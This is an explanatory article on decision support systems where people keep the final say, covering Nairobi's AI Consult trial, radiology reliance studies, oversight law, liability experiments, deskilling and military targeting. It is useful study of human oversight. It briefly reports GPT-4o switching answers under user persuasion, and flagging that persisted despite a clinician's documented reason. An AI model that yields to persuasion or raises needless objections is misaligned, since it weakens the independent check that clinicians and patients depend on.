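# Decision support that leaves the final say to people: flags, disagreement and the cases where both sides are wrong

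## How the arrangement works: a person decides and a system may object

A decision support system is software that assesses the same case as a person and can advise or object, but cannot act. In some high-stakes work, much of it in medicine, a person makes every decision, and such a system displays a warning when a case or plan seems to deserve a second look. The person can follow the warning or ignore it.

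A four-month-old boy came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer (a clinician who sees patients on her own after three years of training and a year's internship), thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her computer with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect present from birth. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the boy on medication. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

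The yellow box came from AI Consult, a tool that the clinic chain Penda Health runs inside its electronic medical record, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes a field of the record (complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs) and moves on, the software sends everything typed so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can then change the plan or leave it as it was.

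Njeri was the decision-maker, the person who takes the action and can ignore the system. The yellow box was a flag, a message from the system that a case or a decision deserves a second look. She and the system had a disagreement, meaning that they favoured different decisions on the same case. If she had dismissed the box and sent the boy home, that would have been an override.

Overriding a tool can prevent an error, or it can mean rejecting right advice, which is called under-reliance. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Both can occur with the same tool, though under-reliance is easier to find in a randomised trial of AI Consult in Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.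 Clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000. Even if those 232 included all 82 alerts that the panel did not endorse, clinicians still rejected sound advice 150 times.

### The interaction loop

The formulation that underlies most of what follows comes from three researchers at the University of Cambridge. Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, split the software in two. One part is a model that does the same task as the person. Above it sits what they call a meta-system, a layer that governs what the person gets to see. Neither part can touch the outside world directly, so the person works as a screen against dangerous actions. Each case then goes through five steps:

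1. A new case *x* arrives.
2. The person states an intended action, *a*<sub>human</sub>.
3. The model proposes an action of its own, *a*<sub>support</sub>, which may be the same or different.
4. The meta-system shows explanations of the proposal, one after another, for as long as the person keeps asking for them.
5. The person ends the exchange and takes a final action *a*, which may be the intended one, the proposed one or something else.

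The explanations in step 4 show how the model reached its answer, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the prediction or by presenting similar examples from its training data. Chan and colleagues restrict the system to these kinds of explanation to reduce the scope for manipulation, and they add an algorithm that learns which ones change a given person's mind. They compare the exchange to a debate, although an unequal one because the person is both a debater and the judge.

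Parts of this arrangement are old. Psychologists have long used a three-stage design called the Judge-Advisor System, in which a person makes a prediction, receives advice, then makes a final decision. The difference between the two answers measures how much the advice influenced the person. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies this design to advice from AI. Medicine has also had "critiquing" programs. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes one, ASTI 3, which checks a doctor's prescription against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and explains in writing why a treatment is not recommended.

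The arrangement works only if the person can still change the decision between steps 2 and 5. Penda first considered running its model only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Korom and colleagues report that this proved too late in testing, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back.

Step 3 requires that the person's stated intention not influence the system's proposal, which in the notation of Chan and colleagues depends only on the case *x*. In AI Consult, however, GPT-4o receives the clinician's notes and diagnosis along with the patient's data. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) suggests that the model is easily swayed by such input. When a domain specialist gave GPT-4o an answer without a supporting view, the model switched from a wrong answer to the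 right one 36.4% of the time. The figure rose to 89.8% when the specialist added a valid clinical view, and was 58.0% when a medical student gave such a view. These switches corrected errors, but a second opinion so easily influenced by the first is a weaker check than the loop requires.

### Four situations

On any given case, the person and the system may each be right or wrong. That makes four situations, and Chan and colleagues argue that a helpful system would behave differently in each. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies. In one of them, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then after seeing the output of a simulated AI system. The table covers the 1,548 recorded judgments and gives a sense of how often each situation occurs.

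| Before any advice | What a helpful system would do | Judgments | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Stay out of the way | 958 (62%) | 947 |
| Only the person right | Help the person to disregard the system | 223 (14%) | 202 |
| Only the system right | Persuade the person to follow | 284 (18%) | 46 |
| Both wrong | Few options | 83 (5%) | 1 |

When the person and the system are both right, extra justification and caveats only waste time, but showing nothing can also be a mistake. An early version of AI Consult displayed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick.

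When only the person is right, the system's objection may lead them to abandon a correct decision. Chan and colleagues suggest warning the person when similar cases were uncommon in the model's training data. A commercial recommender system, which is designed to get its suggestions accepted, would increase the risk. One Penda clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down. If that account is accurate, the clinician was right to prescribe injections and the alerts were useless.

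Flags are meant for the third situation, and Penda's safety reports contain an example. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the software also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, logging alerts without displaying them. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after a visit in which the system generated several red alerts, unseen by the clinician, calling for a closer look at the heart and lungs.

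Three other reports from the same study belong in the last row of the table: a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a missed positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, and a drug unsafe in the first trimester of pregnancy. In each, the clinician erred and the system failed to suggest anything safer. Chan and colleagues offer little for such cases beyond using them to improve the model later, which doesn't help the patient being treated.

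The knee study also shows how far practice can fall short of the ideal. Where only the AI was right, the radiologists stuck with their own wrong answer 238 times out of 284 (under-reliance), and where only they were right, they let wrong advice lead them astray 21 times out of 223 (over-reliance). Their accuracy went from 76% to 77%. Had every disagreement gone to whichever party was right, it would have reached about 95%. (Campagner and colleagues use "under-reliance" for something else, namely the odd case where the person and the AI agree and the person then decides otherwise.)

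A system can't simply do what the second column prescribes, because the rows of the table depend on the right answer, which nobody knows when the decision is due. The system has the case, the person's intention and its own proposal, so it can work out whether the two parties agree, but not who is right. Chan and colleagues call identifying the situation "a very challenging task". In the knee study, where each judgment had two possible answers, the AI was right in 56% of disagreements and the radiologist in the other 44%, so knowing that they disagreed was very little help in deciding who should give way. When they agreed, both were wrong in 8% of cases.

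*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked how often radiologists and an AI tool disagreed about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after a rollout in 2019. Disagreement fell sharply for two years and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned from the tool or just stopped challenging its findings, and the trend over time doesn't show which.

A further limit is that nobody can directly observe the benefit of showing advice for a single decision, as *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. The benefit is the difference between the error a person would make without the advice and the error they would make with it, but the person either sees the advice or doesn't. The researchers therefore give the same case to different people, some with the advice and some without. This lets them estimate the average benefit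 for a population of decision-makers, but not the benefit for a particular person.

Chan and colleagues' algorithm deals only with disagreements between the person and the system, and they acknowledge that it "does implicitly assume that at least one of them is correct". This at-least-one-right assumption sets aside joint errors, where the person and the system are both wrong, whether or not they agree. Chan and colleagues leave learning where both fail for future work.

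### Arrangements that look similar

Under full automation, the system's answer takes effect without anyone checking it, which few people would confuse with what happens at the Nairobi clinic. Learning to defer, as researchers call it, is closer to the clinic's arrangement. A model handles the cases it is suited to and passes the rest, typically the hard ones, to a person. Campagner and colleagues point out that this is delegation, since only one of the two parties makes the final judgment on any case. The person never examines the cases the model keeps, so the model's confident mistakes take effect unchecked.

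Delegation can still be the more accurate choice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave participants visual logic puzzles along with an AI's answer and its probabilities for every option. The participants got 60.5% right. A rule that took the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the participant's, would have got 69.5%. The researchers calculated this benchmark afterwards from the same responses and did not test the rule in a trial. The result suggests that keeping a person in charge of every case may reduce accuracy, a loss that some other benefit would have to justify.

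A third arrangement differs only in its timing, in that the person sees the advice before forming a view. Many tools work this way, and it removes step 2 of the loop. Without a recorded first answer, no one can tell whether a person who agrees with a wrong AI was misled by it or would have made the same mistake alone. The knee study has counts of over-reliance and under-reliance only because the radiologists gave their own answers first.

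However, people seem inclined to defend a view once they have stated it, which may be a drawback of committing first. In another of their studies, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer the puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. The 238 stubborn errors in the knee study are also consistent with this tendency. Neither study was designed to compare the two orders, so it is unclear how much of the stubbornness comes from answering first.

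### What makes a setting high-stakes

The simplest criterion is whether an error could cause severe or irreversible harm. A missed heart defect can kill a patient, whereas a wrong film recommendation wastes an evening.

Accountability is another reason to leave the final say to a person. Someone has to answer for a medical decision or a criminal sentence. Chan and colleagues argue that accountability becomes unclear once an algorithm makes part or all of the decision, and that developers and users may have different incentives. Leaving the final action to a person at least makes it clear who took it.

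Some errors are rare and hard to detect. Chan and colleagues write that machine learning models are often more accurate than experts but fail in ways that escape notice during training, sometimes making mistakes that an expert on the spot could easily correct. Rare harms are also hard to count. About 2% of the 9,691 patients in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues had a treatment failure within 14 days, and six died. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's co-authors, told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A clinic chain that relied on outcome statistics to find a dangerous fault in its software could therefore wait years, and in the meantime the main protection for each patient is a clinician who notices that the advice is wrong.

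## Final authority and effective control

A clinician who notices bad advice protects her patient only if she can act on it. Final authority is the formal right to make the decision that takes effect. Effective control means having the time, information, skill and freedom to use that right well. A hospital can grant final authority in one line of a policy, but effective control is harder to provide because it depends on staffing, software design, training and what happens to people whose overrides turn out to be mistaken.

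### Five conditions for effective control

A person with the final say needs information that doesn't come from the system. Njeri could listen to the boy's heart. Judges in Wisconsin had less to go on when they received scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, because its developer kept the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court let judges consider the scores at sentencing, provided the scores came with a list of concerns about the tool. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this gave judges conflicting guidance, because the court praised such scores as reliable but also warned of errors and bias. A judge can't tell from a general warning whether a particular score is wrong.

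She also needs time, and it has to come before the decision becomes awkward to reverse, which Penda's earliest alerts did not allow.

Besides skill at the job, competence includes knowing how far to trust the machine. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers were free to reject the computer's matches but judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

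Freedom to refuse means that a person can override the system without being penalized too heavily. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag may later face a jury that has heard about it. Researchers have simulated this situation several times.

The last condition is the power to act. In March 2019 a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Ethiopia's investigators reported that the crew cut power to the motor the system was driving, but then could not move the trim by hand. All 157 people on board died. The case shows that a person can have the authority to override a machine and still be physically unable to undo what it has done, although this system acted by itself and so was not decision support.

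### Approving an action and vetoing one

How much a person must do to stay in control depends on how much the machine does. The usual reference is a ten-level scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000):

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
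4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts alone.

Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. AI Consult is at about level 4 for choosing an action and level 1 for carrying it out. Heavy automation of the gathering and analysis can shape a decision that a person formally makes, since people mostly choose among the options they are given. In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, the person states a decision before the computer makes any suggestion, a feature the scale does not account for.

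Silence changes its meaning between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens until the person approves, and at level 6 the action goes ahead unless she objects in time. If she is overloaded or away from her desk, an approval rule leads to no action and a veto rule leads to an unchecked one. Which is safer depends on whether delay or a wrong action does more harm. Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton suggest vetoes for jobs such as blocking suspicious card payments, where decisions are numerous, urgent and easy to reverse. (They would even let the machine prevail in a few cases, such as a truck that pulls over when its driver falls asleep.)

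Approval can also become a formality. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Green points out that, read literally, such laws let even nominal human involvement avoid the restriction. To prevent this, some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often.

A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the radiologists and the AI tool agreed on 96.7% of scans, mainly because most patients had no clot and neither reported one. To detect rubber-stamping, we need to know whether the person would have objected to the wrong answers, and an agreement rate doesn't measure that.

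### The case for human authority, and Green's objection

Besides accountability, another reason to leave decisions to people is that the system lacks context. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, notes that clinical software mostly works from the electronic record, which has missing data and classification errors, and that it can pursue only goals someone has expressed in symbols. He compares it to a navigation app, which accounts for distance and time but not for a driver's wish to see the coast. Similarly, the record may not include a patient's reasons for refusing a treatment.

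People on the spot may also catch the rare software faults described earlier, but often they don't. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that in radiology, baggage screening and face matching, when the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In one of its examples, experienced radiologists identified a type of lung cancer on CT scans with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the AI. People who feel responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

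Green uses this kind of evidence to criticize policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He surveyed 41 of them and found that many ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They do mention three components: the person may override the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Green raises a problem with each. Judges in several US jurisdictions already override risk scores freely, often to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

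Green's larger complaint is that an ineffective safeguard still makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *Loomis* the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it may never change a sentence. If it may, he argues, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

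Oversight rules also move blame from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the clerk or caseworker who clicked "approve". Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

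Green objects to inferring that a tool is safe to use because a person checks it. One reply is that people sometimes do catch the errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Another reply, which is In-Mind's position, is that removing people would be worse because it would give up any chance of people and the AI together outperforming the AI alone. But Green doesn't propose removing people, and neither reply justifies the inference. At most, they show that oversight works in some places, which is a reason to measure it in each place, as he asks.

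His objection is weaker against a system that only flags. A judge reasons with a risk score from the start, whereas a clinician sees a flag after forming a plan and can still provide ordinary care with the software switched off. Researchers can therefore compare care with and without the flags, as they did in the Nairobi trial. The worry about blame remains, because it is much easier to identify the clinician who dismissed a correct alert than the manager who bought a system that raises too many alerts.

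### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

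A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these provisions cover most of the five conditions, with the notable exception of time, because Article 14 sets no minimum review time. The Act also excludes military systems.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponing them entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendment mainly moves deadlines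 and keeps the Act's risk-based approach.

In American law, clinicians' control over decisions helps determine whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. One of them excludes software that analyses medical images, so radiology tools generally stay under device regulation. The fourth, which Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reproduces, requires that the software let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

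The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in guidance that does not bind manufacturers. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. It recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, along with patient-specific information, including what is unknown.

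The FDA also considers time, which Article 14 leaves out. Covington (2026), a law firm, reports the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review at all. This seems right, since an explanation is of little use to someone who has no time to read it. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and software that fails the independent-review criterion is not banned, though it may need to meet the requirements for medical devices.

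### What an override costs the doctor

Neither legal regime does much about a doctor's fear of being sued. If ignoring a flag makes a later error look worse, doctors will follow some flags they believe are wrong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. The mock jurors were most lenient toward the radiologist when an AI tool had missed the bleed too. Half sided with the patient in that case, compared with 56% when the scenario included no AI and nearly three-quarters when the AI had caught the bleed.

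Radiologists may be blamed less for a miss if they read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after. This is a reason to ask people to commit to a view first, apart from any effect on accuracy.

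Telling jurors how often the AI errs also helps the doctor's defense. When the doctor and the AI had both missed the bleed, this information cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from a half to a third.

Treatment decisions are harder to interpret because the advice may be unorthodox. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked US adults about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

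Rejecting advice to give the standard dose means giving an unusual one, so a simple comparison mixes two kinds of departure. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates them:

| Dose the doctor gave | Survey | AI had advised it | AI had advised against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Unusual | 2020 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Standard | 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
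| Unusual | 2023 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

The 2023 figures come from Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The penalty for going against the AI had shrunk by about two-thirds. However, the two surveys recruited and screened people differently, so it is unclear how much attitudes changed. The team also surveyed German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice (5.31) than to accept it (6.03).

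These participants read short stories in which a patient had already come to harm, and they neither deliberated nor heard opposing experts, so the size of the effect in a real courtroom is unknown. The direction is fairly consistent, though, and doctors may respond to the risk whether or not juries behave this way. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the Penn State study, describes the incentive this way: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The resulting caution leads to extra scans and anxiety for patients.

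### Whether control wears away

In the first year of the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the scans that the AI had marked as showing a clot. By the second year they rejected 12%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* suggests learning and deference as possible reasons, and adds that institutions may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

If the radiologists learned, the rejections that disappeared were mostly mistakes, but if they deferred to the AI, some correct rejections disappeared too. The overall diagnosis rate can't show which happened. The AI marked about 11% of scans as positive, so accepting an extra 18% of those would add roughly two diagnoses per hundred scans, which is easy to miss when the rate varied between 7% and 14% over the years. Follow-up scans can't show it either, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days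 and a clot can dissolve in the meantime.

Individual records are at best weak evidence that radiologists came to defer to the flags. By the fifth year the median radiologist rejected no positive flags. But a radiologist reading the median number of these scans, about five a month, would see only around seven positive flags a year, and might accept them all because they were all correct. The most sceptical radiologists' rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30%, then rose to 50%, which is inconsistent with all radiologists simply giving in to the flags.

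Deference to a tool might end when it is switched off, but any loss of skill would remain. Evidence on deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

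That is a large drop for three months, and deskilling may not explain all of it. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of a similar tool. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the tool, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate after removal was no better or worse than before they had the tool. The six experienced doctors' rate barely changed across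 the three periods.

In the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, but cautions that the study team included developers of the software. Deskilling on the scale of the Polish result now looks unlikely to be typical. None of these studies covers doctors who train with the tool from their first day and never build the unaided skill.

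### Seconds per target

Military targeting is a hard case for effective control because a wrong approval can kill someone within hours and outsiders can rarely check what the reviewer saw. The most detailed allegations concern Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza.

Unnamed intelligence officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reports that the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. It adds that intelligence staff knew the system was about 90% accurate and spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Common Dreams quotes an officer, B., who spent 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being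 a stamp of approval".

If this is accurate, giving officers more time would not have been enough to fix the review. The main danger was mistaking a civilian man for a militant, and confirming that the target is male can't detect that error. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 wrong names. B. also said that the officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later came to rely on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes such hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

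The Israeli military rejects this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF says that a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of expected civilian harm. It also says that no tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

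Much of both accounts could be true, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The IDF's account is clear about who has final authority, but it doesn't include the review times, rejection rates or error rates needed to judge effective control. The officers do give review times, but they are a few anonymous people whose experience may not have been typical.

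Critics raised similar doubts at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Advocates of Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, say that it makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for either claim.

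## When a system should raise a flag

People can examine flagged cases properly only if there aren't too many of them. Every flag takes up attention, and most decisions are right to begin with, so a system that flags decisions with even a small chance of error will mostly interrupt people who have made no mistake. Its designers have to choose how likely an error must be before the system raises a flag.

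### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, is the standard way to describe this choice. The system gives each decision a suspicion score. Wrong decisions tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The designers set a threshold, and the system flags every decision that scores above it. A flag on a wrong decision is a hit, and a flag on a right one is a false alarm. A wrong decision that the system doesn't flag is a miss.

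Lowering the threshold for a flag produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, designers need a score that better separates right decisions from wrong ones, which usually means better data or a better model.

Suppose people make 10,000 decisions and get 60 wrong. The system flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
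|---|---|---|---|
| Decision wrong | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Decision right | 497 | 9,443 | 9,940 |
| Total | 551 | 9,449 | 10,000 |

Only 54 of the 551 flags, about 10%, are correct. The system is still informative, because a flagged decision has a 9.8% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.6% for all decisions and 0.06% for unflagged ones. Most flags are false because there are 166 right decisions for every wrong one. If 600 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong instead of 60, 53% of the same system's flags would be correct. With only 60 wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for half the flags to be correct.

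According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven gave a medical reason to act before the patient's next regular visit.

### A rule for flagging

A flag that is right one time in ten can still be worth raising. The system should flag a decision when the expected gain from correcting a mistake exceeds the cost of the person's attention plus the expected harm of talking them out of a right decision:

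*p* × *c* × *B* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *L*

where

- *p* is the chance that the person is wrong, given what the system knows about the case;
- *c* is the chance that the flag makes a person who is wrong correct the decision;
- *B* is the benefit of that correction;
- *k* is the cost of the attention;
- *m* is the chance that the flag misleads a person who is right;
- *L* is the harm if it does.

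Solving for *p* shows that the system should flag when *p* is greater than the threshold (*k* + *mL*) / (*cB* + *mL*). The table shows how the threshold changes. The values are invented, except for *c* and *m* in the last row, which come from the radiologists in the knee study.

| Situation | *c* | *m* | *B* | *L* | *k* | Flag if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 2% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 5.8% |
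| The person is busier | 50% | 2% | 100 | 100 | 5 | 13% |
| Leaving an error in place is ten times worse | 50% | 2% | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Abandoning a right decision is ten times worse | 50% | 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 30% |
| Both are ten times worse | 50% | 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 4.0% |
| People respond as in the knee study | 16.2% | 9.4% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 41% |

High stakes alone are a weak reason to flag more. When the harm from missing an error and the harm from abandoning a right decision grow together, the threshold for flagging hardly moves, because a flag can do more damage as well as more good. The threshold drops steeply only if missing an error is much worse than abandoning a right decision, for example when a flag leads only to a quick, harmless repeat test.

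The rule applies to each flag separately. The 551 flags in the example have, on average, a 10% chance of being right, which is above the starting threshold of 5.8%. But the weakest might have only a 2% chance, and the system would do better to leave those out.

The last row is the most worrying because the threshold would be 37% even if flags took up no attention. Flags that are right one time in ten would therefore do net harm to people who responded like those radiologists. But the radiologists saw a full answer from the AI on every scan, and a flag that only asks for a second look may mislead people less.

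Advice can mislead people in other settings too. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first answer was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's answer made the person's prediction worse in 32% of those cases.

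### The missile warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

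The base rate here was very low. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day was one in 100,000, that the system never missed one, and that it raised a false alarm once every 1,000 days. An alarm would then be right about 1% of the time. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he had thought the odds were fifty-fifty. Nobody could have known the true figure, because no such attack had ever happened and relations that autumn were very tense.

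In the rule's terms, *B* and *L* were both enormous, so suppressing the warning would have been as hard to defend as acting on it. The remaining option was to make *m* as small as possible by checking the warning against evidence that did not come from the satellites. Petrov could do this with the radar.

### How people respond to alarms

The rule treats the chance of correction as fixed, but that chance depends on how the system has behaved so far. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, worked out some of the consequences for cockpits and power plants. They modelled an automatic monitor and a human operator as two noisy detectors whose evidence partly overlaps. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and operator together,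 and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains. Operators with little else to do can investigate many doubtful alarms, but may investigate hardly any properly when they are busy.

People also respond to the absence of a warning. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when none does. People have reason to comply less when a system raises false alarms and to rely less when it misses problems. In the worked example, a sensible person would check each flagged case and trust the system almost completely when it raises no flag, since it is wrong in only 6 of those 9,449 cases. People don't seem to manage this well. In the experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants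 did not make the best use of a warning system's information, whether or not the information was valid.

One remedy is a graded alarm, which shows how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a numerical display for signals. Graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. AI Consult uses a similar scale of green, yellow and red.

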